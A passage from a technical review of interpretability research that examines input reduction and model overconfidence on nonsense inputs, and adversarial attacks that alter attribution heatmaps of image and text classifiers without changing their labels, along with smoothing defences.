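The model still gets all of these examples right, because the procedure keeps its prediction unchanged. People do much worse on four of the five rows, but their accuracy on SNLI neutral falls by less than three points. This is probably because "neutral" is a natural answer when a hypothesis contains too little information to judge, so people can be right without learning anything from the words.

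The reduced hypotheses still carry some information about the correct label. The three SNLI percentages average 47%, whereas they would average 33% if the workers' answers were unrelated to the correct label. The VQA preference of 61.60% is also some way from the even split that Feng and colleagues describe. "Almost random" is a fair description of the SQuAD and SNLI preferences, but too strong for the results as a whole.

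A reduced text can also have a clear answer that differs from the model's. One SNLI premise describes a "well dressed man and woman dancing in the street". The hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", and the model still predicted contradiction with 0.706 confidence. Most readers would say the premise entails "dancing".

### The "Broncos" question

In one SQuAD paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA predicts the start and end of the answer separately and selects the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. The table shows how the question changes with each deletion, and the products are calculated from the published probabilities.

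| Question | Start | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
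| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first word removed is "Broncos", which had the lowest gradient score. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still selects "Stanford University" with a confidence of around 0.9. Only deleting "Where" lowers that confidence, though the answer stays the same.

A heatmap of the original question would leave "Broncos" pale. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, though a user might conclude that the attribution method had failed. The low score was correct because deleting the word made almost no difference, but the model should have depended on that word.

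Their reading is convincing as an account of the deletion, but the deletion doesn't show that the model ignores "Broncos". The phrase "practiced at Stanford University" fits a question beginning "Where did … practice" better than "practice facility" does, so the verb alone may have been enough to select the answer. The model might also use the team's name, in which case the two cues are redundant and deleting either one changes little. Asking where the Panthers practised would separate these possibilities. If the model still answered "Stanford University", it would be ignoring the name. If it switched to San Jose State, the name would matter and leave-one-out would have missed it. The new question also has the advantage of being an ordinary sentence.

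### Overconfidence, or patterns in the data?

Feng and colleagues propose two causes, and the first is overconfidence. Standard training pushes a model to give the correct label of each training example a probability close to 1. None of those examples is nonsense, so training doesn't teach the model to lower its confidence when a question stops making sense. Researchers had already found image classifiers that were highly confident about pure noise. To test whether training for too long was responsible, Feng and colleagues repeated input reduction on DrQA after every pass through the training data. The results were similar at earlier stages, so stopping sooner would not have helped.

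Another explanation is that the leftover words do predict the label in these datasets. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found image classifiers that remained confident with 95% of the image hidden. It describes the remaining pixels as valid statistical patterns in the benchmark that are enough for high accuracy on the test set. SNLI has well-known patterns of this kind. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) studied words that earlier research had linked to particular SNLI labels. "Nobody" was the highest-scored word in every contradiction example that contained it. "Contradiction" is therefore a reasonable prediction from "nobody" alone, though a person who hasn't studied the dataset would have no good reason to make it.

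One result in the original study fits this explanation. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples, fifty per class, to a second, differently designed model, and it made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time. Quirks of a single network would probably not carry over so well, but both models could have learned the same patterns from SNLI. Feng and colleagues acknowledge these patterns but attribute the results mainly to poor estimates of uncertainty.

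The two explanations are compatible, since a word may justify a probability of 0.7 while the model outputs 0.95. Human accuracy can't settle how much each contributes, because people don't know the dataset's patterns. A more direct check would be to take random fragments from held-out texts and compare the model's confidence on them with its accuracy. The fragments must be random because input reduction selects the ones on which the model happens to keep its answer. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) shows how strong the effect of such selection can be. For random images and random labels, a gradient-guided search found small sets of pixels that the classifier assigned to the chosen label with over 90% confidence. Such a set may be unrelated to the classifier's original decision. A ten-word question has only 1,023 non-empty subsets, so a search has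 far fewer options than in an image, but selection still has some effect.

### When one deletion reorders the heatmap

The second proposed cause is that deleting one word can sharply change another word's score. In another SQuAD question, "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" has the highest leave-one-out score after "contest" is deleted. Deleting "QuickBooks", which then has the lowest score, makes "advertisement" the lowest-scored word.

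Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, and second-order sensitivity is how much the scores change. A word can have a small effect on the output and a large effect on the other words' scores. Leave-one-out arithmetic explains why. Write aⱼ(x) for the score of word j in text x, and x₋ᵢ for the text without word i. Expanding both sides in terms of the model's outputs shows that

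aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x₋ᵢ) = aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x₋ⱼ)

Deleting word i therefore changes word j's score by as much as deleting j would change i's. Input reduction picks a word i for which aᵢ(x) is low, but a low aᵢ(x) gives no information about aᵢ(x₋ⱼ), the score word i would have if j were missing.

Here are invented outputs that would produce the "advertisement" result.

| Question contains | Probability of the answer |
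|---|---|
| Both words | 0.90 |
| "advertisement" only | 0.90 |
| "QuickBooks" only | 0.60 |
| Neither word | 0.89 |

At first, "advertisement" scores 0.30 and "QuickBooks" scores 0. After "QuickBooks" is removed, "advertisement" scores only 0.01. In this example, "QuickBooks" pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and "advertisement" matters only because it prevents that. Both heatmaps are correct, but neither shows how the two words interact. The original study similarly notes that a heatmap suggests a weighted sum of words even when the model combines them in a more complicated way.

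It illustrates the reordering with one question and gives no rate for the dataset. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, measured something similar in a newer language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took its solutions to 1,000 arithmetic word problems and repeatedly deleted the token whose removal least reduced the likelihood of the remaining solution and the answer. A ranking recomputed at the previous stage predicted the next deletions better than the ranking from the complete solution did, especially after a moderate amount of deletion. This is expected, because the text at the previous stage is almost the same, but the gap shows that scores from a complete text can be a poor guide to a shortened one. Singh and Hakkani-Tür present their rankings only as measurements of how the likelihood responds to deletion, not as faithful explanations.

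### Training the model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence by continuing to train the models on reduced texts. They ran input reduction on the whole training set, collected the shortest versions x̃ of each text, and maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum is the ordinary training objective for complete texts with their correct labels. In the second, H is the entropy of the model's output, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, it is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 when one label has probability 0.99. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of complete texts and two of reduced ones.

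The table gives results before and after this fine-tuning. The last two SNLI rows are averages over its three labels.

| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score on complete inputs | 77.41 → 78.03 | 85.71 → 85.72 | 61.61 → 61.54 |
| Mean words left after reduction | 2.27 → 4.97 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 2.30 → 2.87 |
| Human score on reduced inputs | 31.72 → 51.61 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 40.60 → 51.85 |
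| Preferred input reduction to random | 53.70 → 62.75 | 47.6 → 55.5 | 61.60 → 61.88 |

The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence was 0.52 instead of 0.91. As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned other models on texts of the same lengths with words deleted at random. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced texts longer, so the benefit depended on the texts that input reduction had found.

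The longer remainders are weak evidence that the models became easier to interpret, because the training lowered the models' confidence on the outputs of input reduction, the same procedure used in the test. The human results are more independent of the training, but they vary by task. On SQuAD, both measures improved clearly. On SNLI, people's accuracy rose by only two points and fell slightly for neutral examples. On VQA, accuracy rose but the preference over random deletion stayed the same, so the extra half a word per question may account for much of the gain. None of these measures tests whether heatmaps of complete texts became more faithful.

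Maximum entropy is also a questionable target. If "nobody" does indicate a contradiction, the model shouldn't split its probability evenly between the three labels. Hase and colleagues instead trained on incomplete texts with their correct labels, which rewards the model for matching the true probability of each label given the fragment. For contradiction, that probability is high given "nobody" and low given "did". This seems a better way to get sensible confidence on short texts, though it doesn't target the fragments that input reduction finds.

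### If the reduced texts are unlike anything in training

The reduced texts probably lie outside the training distribution, but how much this matters depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. It does not affect Feng and colleagues' claim that the models are confident about nonsense, since they wanted to test the models on nonsense. Real users may also give a search engine or chatbot incomplete questions, and either system would be wrong to answer "Where did practice Super?" confidently.

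Conclusions about the original decision are much less secure, because only the first round of scores describes the model's behaviour on the original text. Each later round describes its behaviour on a text with more words removed. In the "Broncos" example, the evidence is fairly good because the important deletion comes first and leaves a nearly normal sentence. But the word "did" remaining at the end of the Tesla reduction doesn't show that the model relied on it when given the full question.

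The drops in output after each deletion add up to the difference between the first output and the last. For the first five deletions in the "Broncos" example, the total is 0.80 − 0.84 = −0.04, so those five words together appear to contribute nothing. In reverse, the sequence of deletions is one of the many orders in which a Shapley calculation would add the words. Input reduction picks an order that delays any loss of confidence for as long as possible, so the words left at the end get all the credit. A word deleted early could still have a large Shapley value, because it might matter in most of the other orders.

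The remaining credit may even be zero. A model that must choose a span or a label will produce one even for an empty question, and that output may happen to match the original prediction. Feng and colleagues don't report what their models do with an empty question. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether "did" triggers the answer or just doesn't interfere with it.

### Does the result carry over to single texts?

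In tasks with paired inputs, the procedure shortens only one input, and the other can supply much of the answer. The Tesla paragraph mentions only a few things the money could have been spent on. "Flower?" next to a picture of a yellow flower is enough for a model to answer "yellow" if many questions in the dataset ask about colour. A sentiment classifier has no second input, so the procedure deletes words from the only evidence it has.

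A short remainder is also less suspicious when the input is a single text. When the earlier tanh classifier is given "superb", "moving" and "film", input reduction deletes "film", then one of the adjectives, and stops at a single word with an output of 0.964. This is reasonable, since any reader would call a review positive from "superb" alone. Feng and colleagues chose paired tasks because a person obviously can't answer them from one or two words. They say that sentiment analysis and a quiz task, both with single inputs, gave similar results, but they publish no numbers for either.

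Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, report results for both kinds of task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five datasets and damaged the validation texts in nine ways. One of these, "Drop", deletes the lowest-scored half of the tokens in a single step. The last column is scaled so that 0% is chance and 100% means every label stayed the same.

| Dataset | Input | Same label after Drop | Chance | Adjusted for chance |
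|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | Pair | 69.4% | 33.3% | 54% |
| SNLI (entailment) | Pair | 72.7% | 33.3% | 59% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | Pair | 76.7% | 50.0% | 53% |
| QQP (paraphrase) | Pair | 80.4% | 50.0% | 61% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Single | 82.5% | 50.0% | 65% |

The single-text task is at least as stable as the others. Across all types of damage, RoBERTa's average confidence on SST-2 was 99.13%, compared with 99.75% on intact reviews. It classified "a–n won do to franchise", what remained of an unfavourable sentence, as negative with a probability of 99.96%. The overconfidence isn't confined to paired tasks or to the LSTMs of 2018.

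Drop is a milder test than input reduction, however, and its published formula is ambiguous. The formula multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient of the loss, so a word that supports the correct label gets a negative score under the usual first-order estimate. Unless the code reverses the sign, Drop would delete the supporting words first, which would make the unchanged labels even more surprising.

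Gupta and colleagues also argue that the damaged texts should have no label, because crowd workers found about 86% of the Drop examples incomprehensible. When workers tried to classify damaged texts, they got 35% right, compared with 77% for the originals, but that test covered only entailment. The argument goes too far for sentiment. The sentiment of "Superb moving" is clear even though it isn't a sentence. In another experiment in the same paper, RoBERTa trained only on shuffled reviews reached 91.97% accuracy on normal ones, compared with about 94% for ordinary training, so the words of a review evidently carry most of the information about its label, even in the wrong order.

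The number of words left is therefore a poor measure for someone checking a sentiment or toxicity classifier. A better test is whether people who see only those words choose the same label as the model, as in the original human test. The check also requires the model's outputs for an empty text and for random fragments of the same length. If a binary classifier gives an empty text a 0.9 probability of being positive, almost any positive review can be reduced to no words without changing the predicted label.

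Some researchers use input reduction itself to explain predictions. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied it to BERT models that classify the sentiment towards one target in a review, such as the food. It kept the words naming the target from being deleted and treated the words that remained as the most important. Like the original study, it says that the model's confidence has to be meaningful on unfamiliar inputs for the method to work. The results above suggest that it often isn't.

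### Replacing the confidence measure

If unreliable confidence causes the problem, a different measure of certainty might improve the scores. Wallace and two colleagues, who had all worked on the original study, tried this shortly afterwards. Their method stores the model's internal vectors at each layer for every training text. For a new text, it finds the 75 training texts with the most similar vectors at each layer and calculates the share that belong to the predicted class. They call this share conformity and use it in place of the softmax probability, so a word's score is the fall in conformity when the word is removed. Accuracy hardly changed, with an LSTM on film-review sentences scoring 86.6% with neighbours and 86.7% with softmax.

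On review sentences averaging 20.23 words, conformity highlighted an average of 3.65 words, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for gradient × input. Wallace and colleagues also built 66 positive sentences with phrases such as "terribly impressive", where "terribly" is praise. Leave-one-out and gradient × input both ranked "terribly" as nearly the most negative word in the sentence, with average ranks of 1.68 and 1.1 (1 is the most negative). Its average rank with conformity was 7.9.

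These improvements are mainly in plausibility, and conformity scores describe the nearest-neighbour version of the classifier, which uses a different decision rule from the softmax version. Better evidence comes from the SNLI words that are known to give away the label. "Competition", a sign of a neutral example, had an average rank of 2.33 with conformity and 5.56 with ordinary leave-one-out, where 1 is the most important. But the method misses repeated evidence. When a review expresses praise in four ways, deleting one of them barely affects the neighbours, and sometimes no word gets a high score. The paper doesn't report whether input reduction leaves more sensible words when conformity scores determine which words to remove.

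A simpler idea is to correct the confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Wallace and colleagues found that this did not improve the heatmaps. For a binary classifier, the reason is that dividing the logit difference by a positive constant preserves the order of the probabilities after each possible deletion, so leave-one-out ranks the words as before. It also can't change the predicted label, so input reduction stops at the same place. Gupta and colleagues tested two methods that act during training instead, label smoothing and focal loss. These roughly halved the calibration error on normal MNLI texts, from 0.11 to 0.06 and 0.05, but the share of labels that stayed the same after gradient-guided damage barely changed, from 60.65% to 59.51% and 60.32%.

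Training on damaged texts worked better. With an entropy term like Feng and colleagues', the share of unchanged labels fell to an average of 35%, but accuracy on normal texts dropped by more than one point in some cases. Gupta and colleagues had more success adding an "invalid" class. On SST-2, their classifier recognised 96.35% of damaged texts while losing about 1.3 points of accuracy. Rejecting the original model's low-confidence predictions caught only 35.79%.

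### Newer models

The basic result has held for other architectures. Gupta and colleagues compared eleven models on MNLI, from LSTMs to large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and between 67.1% and 75.8% of labels stayed the same when the inputs were damaged. The larger versions did slightly worse than the smaller ones. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) applied input reduction to a recurrent network that turns arithmetic problems into equations. On average, the network first gave a wrong equation after 62.3% of the words had been removed. In one case it was 99% confident with only "his number0 each his number1 many" left. The paper describes this input as almost free of information, but "each" is common in multiplication and division problems, and two numbers allow only a few equations.

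No one appears to have published a repeat of the full test, including its human comparison, on a model released in 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent work, *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt that asked language models to turn programming requests into logical formulas. It tested six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The algorithm deletes whole segments first and then smaller ones, and it keeps a deletion only if the model still produces the same formulas for two test cases in both of two runs. On average, it removed 65.3% of the characters. The explanatory prose disappeared, and mostly identifiers, constraints and logical expressions remained.

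That outcome is closer to the ideal result of input reduction, since the remaining text is recognisably relevant to the task. But the models had to reproduce whole formulas, which is much harder to do by accident than keeping one of two or three labels. The deletions were also limited to the examples in a single prompt and left the requests intact. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a prompted model would classify a review confidently from one meaningless word.

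Research on overconfidence suggests the problem persists. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models rate their own answers too highly, and that presenting an answer as if the user had written it reduces the effect. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that models often give wrong final answers with high confidence even after writing that the information is insufficient. Both papers studied answers to complete questions, so neither shows how confident the models would be if most of a question's words were removed.

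## Changing the explanation but not the label: Ghorbani et al. (2019)

Feng and colleagues showed that deleting one word can reorder a heatmap, but a deletion is a large change to a short question. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can change just as much when the input looks the same to a person. They experimented only on images, where an attacker can alter every pixel by an amount too small to see. Their mathematical analysis also applies to text classifiers, although they measure the size of a change in a way that doesn't work for text.

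### The optimization problem

Write x for the image, δ for the change to it, I(x) for its attribution, and D for a measure of how much two attributions differ. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

D(I(x), I(x + δ))

under two conditions. No pixel value may change by more than ε, and the network must predict the same class for x + δ as for x. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 allows each one to move by about 3% of its range. The limit applies to each pixel separately, which means the attacker can change all of them at once.

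The scores explain the logit of the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues take the scores' absolute values and divide them by their sum, so each image's scores add up to 1. An edit that doubles every score therefore counts as no change. They use three attacks, each with its own version of D.

- The top-k attack reduces the share of importance that belongs to the k pixels with the highest original scores.
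- The mass-center attack moves the heatmap's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by importance) as far as possible.
- The targeted attack increases the importance of a region that the attacker has chosen.

In the first two attacks, the software calculates how D responds to each pixel value, moves every value by 0.5 in the direction that increases D, and cuts back any change larger than ε. After 300 rounds, it picks the image with the largest D among those that still have the original label.

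The attack needs the gradient of a gradient, which is a problem for the many image networks that use ReLU units. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Its slope is constant on each side of zero, so its second derivative is zero on both sides and can't guide the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, and found that the resulting images also worked against the original network.

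As a control, Ghorbani et al. changed each pixel by ε, the most an attack is allowed to change it, and chose at random whether to add or subtract.

### What happened to the heatmaps

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and a pretrained network called SqueezeNet. A second experiment used the much smaller images of CIFAR-10 and a network that Ghorbani and colleagues trained, which reached 73% accuracy. Both experiments tested saliency, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with 100 steps.

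On ImageNet, adding random noise of size 8 left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after, for all three methods. Two randomly chosen sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%, since each image has roughly 50,000 pixels. The top-k and mass-center attacks reduced the overlap much further, and they changed the heatmaps considerably even at size 2. Integrated gradients heatmaps changed least under both noise and attack.

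The network's confidence hardly changed, and in three published examples of the mass-center attack it rose. In a photograph of a truck, the targeted attack moved the focus of all three heatmaps to a cloud above the truck, but the label remained "trailer truck". The paper reports no average results for this attack because each image needs its own target region. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which score training examples instead of pixels. After a change of size 8, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

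### Does a shift of one pixel count?

The 30% figure overstates how much random noise visibly changes the heatmaps. Ghorbani and colleagues say that noise didn't substantially change the heatmaps' overall shape, and that the movement of the centre of mass matched people's impressions better than overlap did.

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) report that random noise can look as strong as a deliberate attack when measured by top-k overlap, because this measure treats a pixel as lost even if its importance has moved to the pixel next to it. Their alternative counts a top pixel as kept if a top pixel in the other heatmap lies within a chosen distance. For one photograph of a flower after a top-k attack, the overlap was 0.14. Allowing a distance of one pixel raised it to 0.37, and allowing two raised it to 0.62. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST,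 two sets of very small images, allowing one pixel raised it from about 40% to over 90%.

Some of that increase would appear even between unrelated heatmaps. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues compared the top 100. If those 100 were scattered at random, the three-by-three squares around them would cover about 70% of the image, so an unrelated heatmap would score about that much. Real heatmaps are more clustered and cover less, but the 90% is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would give. The criticism still seems right for random noise, but it doesn't explain a heatmap that moves from a truck to a cloud.

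### The Hessian argument

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the attacks with the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the gradient for input i changes as input j changes. If S is the score and H its Hessian, then for a small δ

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

A linear model S = w · x has the gradient w everywhere, so H is zero and no edit can change its saliency. The simplest model with a gradient that can change is S = g(w · x), where g is a curved function such as tanh. Its gradient is g′(w · x)w, and the edit changes that by about g″(w · x)(w · δ)w. Dividing the second expression by the first, one component at a time, gives the relative change in each score:

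(w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

The attacker controls only w · δ, which is largest when δ raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Its maximum is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

That sum grows with the number of inputs even if the length of w stays the same. Suppose w has length 1 and n equal weights. Each weight is 1/√n, so they add up to √n, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000 inputs. The table also assumes, for illustration, that g is tanh, w · x is 0.5, and ε is 0.01.

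| Inputs | Each weight | Sum of weights | w · δ | Predicted change in every score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | −9.2% | −9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | −92% | −77% |

No input changes by more than 0.01 in either row, but 10,000 tiny changes in the right directions add up to a large one. The prediction is less accurate in the second row because w · x has changed too much for the approximation to hold.

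The CIFAR-10 results fit this account, because the images have fewer pixels and their heatmaps were harder to change. But the two experiments also used different networks, so pixel count may not be the only reason.

The example doesn't explain the effect of random noise. With random signs, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so w · δ is typically about 0.01 in size whether there are 100 inputs or 10,000. Every score would then change by about 0.9%. The low overlap under noise must have another cause, such as many pixels with nearly equal scores near the cut-off, or a more complicated network.

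A more serious limitation is that the formula for the relative change is the same for every input, so all the scores grow or shrink by the same factor. Their order stays the same, and once they are divided by their sum, the attribution is unchanged. By the measures used in the experiments, g(w · x) is therefore perfectly stable. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a related quantity, the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. It has the same limitation, because it would assign g(w · x) a positive curvature although the ranking can never change.

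### What it takes to reorder the scores

Reordering requires a network with parts that respond to different inputs. For example, a network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ plus a ReLU of x₁ − x₂. At (1.01, 1.00), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first input gets all the importance. Lowering the first input by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 leaves the output at 1.01 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the second input now gets all the importance.

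The gradient jumps because the edit moves the input across a kink, a boundary between two regions where the function has different slopes. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the decision boundaries of large networks as roughly straight pieces joined at many such kinks. A small change is enough to move an input near a kink into a region with a different gradient.

### Why the label can stay the same

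Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in a model of the form g(w · x), the edit that changes the gradient most also changes the output most, so an attack on the explanation would also be an attack on the prediction. They show that this isn't true of a two-layer network.

Suppose the hidden units' weight vectors are at right angles to each other. The score rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, which combines the weight vectors of all the units. The gradient changes fastest in the direction of a single unit's weight vector, the one for which curvature and weights together are largest. If h units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is 1/√h, so the angle is 45° for two units and 84° for 100.

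The angle matters because the change in the score is approximately ∇S · δ, which is zero when δ is perpendicular to the gradient. An attacker can then change the heatmap with little effect on the score. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a version of their network with softplus in place of ReLU. They describe the two directions as orthogonal.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in a space of that size usually meet within 2° of a right angle. The measured right angle therefore suggests that the two directions are unrelated, not that a mechanism keeps them perpendicular. Unrelated directions are enough for an attacker to change the explanation without changing the label.

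### Choosing the new heatmap

Ghorbani and colleagues mostly tried to make the new heatmap as different as possible from the old one. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new heatmap in advance. For a target map t, they used gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where h is the attribution, f is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target and the second holds the outputs still.

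"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" (Dombrowski et al., 2019) attacked 100 random ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods on the VGG-16 network. Each attack aimed to produce a chosen heatmap, usually that of another image, so that a picture of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. One manipulated heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Every image kept its label, and the median change in the outputs was only about 0.001. The method also worked on three other networks. Monitoring the classifier's confidence would not reveal such an attack, because all the class probabilities stay nearly the same.

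Their explanation is geometric. All the images with exactly the same output form a surface, much as all the points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. If the gradient turns sharply while the image stays on the surface, the surface must bend sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

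largest curvature × distance along the surface

The distance between two points along a bent surface can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look identical may be far apart along it. ReLU makes the problem worse because its kinks are points of infinite curvature.

### Smoothing the explanation

This bound is proportional to β, the parameter in the softplus function (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which is close to ReLU when β is large and curves gently when β is small. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore use the original network for predictions but compute the heatmap on a copy with softplus units and a β of around 1, a method they call β-smoothing. Lowering β restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images, and attacks designed against β-smoothing were much less successful than attacks on ordinary heatmaps.

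SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, protected the heatmaps about as well as β-smoothing. It typically needs 10 to 50 copies, while β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single layer, the two methods are the same if SmoothGrad uses infinitely many copies and a particular kind of noise.

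Here is what different methods give for max(x₁, x₂) before and after the small edit. All the methods that need a baseline use zero.

| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Shapley values | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 1 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

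The ranking flips in every row, so a rank correlation would show the same complete reversal for all five methods, even though the sizes of the changes are very different. Integrated gradients passes the completeness check both times, yet moves all the credit from one input to the other. It was the most stable method in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, but this example shows that its stability is not guaranteed.

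Smoothing gives steady scores because they are computed from a slightly different function. With β = 1, the softplus copy outputs 1.70 at both points, while the original network outputs 1.01. The copy's nearly equal scores are misleading about the original network's local behaviour, since a tiny change to the second input at the first point would have no effect. They are more useful for finding which inputs could have produced the output, because either one could have done so almost alone. Shapley values are also nearly equal, and computing them doesn't require changing the network.

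Leave-one-out scores also have some protection. Each score is the difference between two outputs, so it can't change by more than the combined change in those outputs. An attacker who keeps the full input's output steady has to change the reduced input's output rather than the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues didn't test occlusion, so their results don't show how hard this is for images.

### Are the attribution methods broken?

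Ghorbani and colleagues say that the interpretations are vulnerable, but that the interpretation methods are doing what they are supposed to do. Saliency measures how the network responds to tiny changes at one particular input, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack. The heatmaps differ because the attack changes the input, and the network's sensitivity is different at the new one.

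This defence is correct for saliency, and max(x₁, x₂) is a clear example. However, a doctor looking at a heatmap of a scan wants to know which part of the scan led to the diagnosis, not how tiny changes to pixels would affect it, and may examine that part more closely. If an invisible edit can move the highlighted area, the heatmap is a poor guide to what led to the diagnosis, even though it shows the gradient accurately. The defence is also weaker for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, because people use them to divide the output among the inputs rather than to measure local sensitivity.

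Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the tests, arguing that small edits to an image mainly reveal how fragile the network is. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the random noise was limited to 0.05, and 85% when the limit was 0.06. They propose comparing the attributions of two images only if both the images and their logits for the predicted class are close. To produce suitable comparisons, they train a separate image generator for each original image.

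Checking the logit is sensible, but it doesn't separate the method's failures from the network's, as Kiourti and colleagues intend it to. The manipulated images of Dombrowski and colleagues have almost the same outputs as the originals but completely different gradients, so a perfectly accurate saliency method would fail the new test on them. Kiourti and colleagues also weaken the condition by allowing a large difference between logits in their own experiments.

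### From pixels to words

Ivankay and colleagues found that text can also be edited to change a classifier's explanation but not its label. The attacks on images follow a gradient in small steps, and *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) points out that such attacks don't apply directly to text. A shifted embedding may not match any word, as *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) notes, so the attacker has to try actual substitutions.

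Swapping words for synonyms gives an attacker far fewer options than changing pixels. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 colour values, and with ε = 8 most of them can take 17 whole-number values. A 20-word sentence with ten synonyms for each word has 200 versions with one swap and about 1.16 million with three swaps or fewer. The attacker also can't choose separately whether each embedding value rises or falls, because a synonym changes all of a word's values together. The argument that many tiny changes add up therefore doesn't transfer to text, even though a sentence may have thousands of embedding values.

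But each word swap is a much larger step. In the earlier tanh classifier, replacing "moving" with a weaker synonym changed its embedding from 2 to 0.5. The Hessian formula approximates the effect of small changes, so it may be inaccurate for a swap this large. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) derives a bound that also holds for large steps and doesn't require the output to stay constant. The gradient changes by at most the largest size of the Hessian times the length of the path between the two inputs. For a word swap the path is long, so the bound may allow almost any change in the heatmap.

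No word swap is invisible in the way a 3% change to a pixel is. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses several measures of text similarity to judge how close two texts are and how noticeable the edit is. None of these measures can show that an edit is too small to matter as clearly as ε does for images. For example, replacing "superb" with "good" keeps the topic and the sentiment but weakens the praise, so a faithful attribution may have to change.

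A swap can change gradient × input scores even in a linear model, which is completely stable under saliency. If the output is the sum of w · e over all the words, gradient × input gives each word the score w · e. The new word has a new embedding, so it should get a new score, but the words the attacker left alone keep theirs. If the scores of those words change in a real classifier, the change comes from the way the network combines words.

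The measures of similarity need adjusting too. Kamath and colleagues can ignore a shift of one or two pixels because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but in "not bad", a shift of one word changes the explanation. The centre of mass is also unhelpful, because the average position of the important words in a sentence has no obvious meaning.

A random control transfers to text more easily. The analyst can replace words with randomly chosen synonyms, keep the versions whose predicted label stays the same, and measure how much the scores change without an attack. As with random-sign noise, the comparison is fair only if the random edits are about as large as the deliberate ones. For example, three deliberate swaps should be compared with three random swaps, with the same limits on how much the meaning may change.

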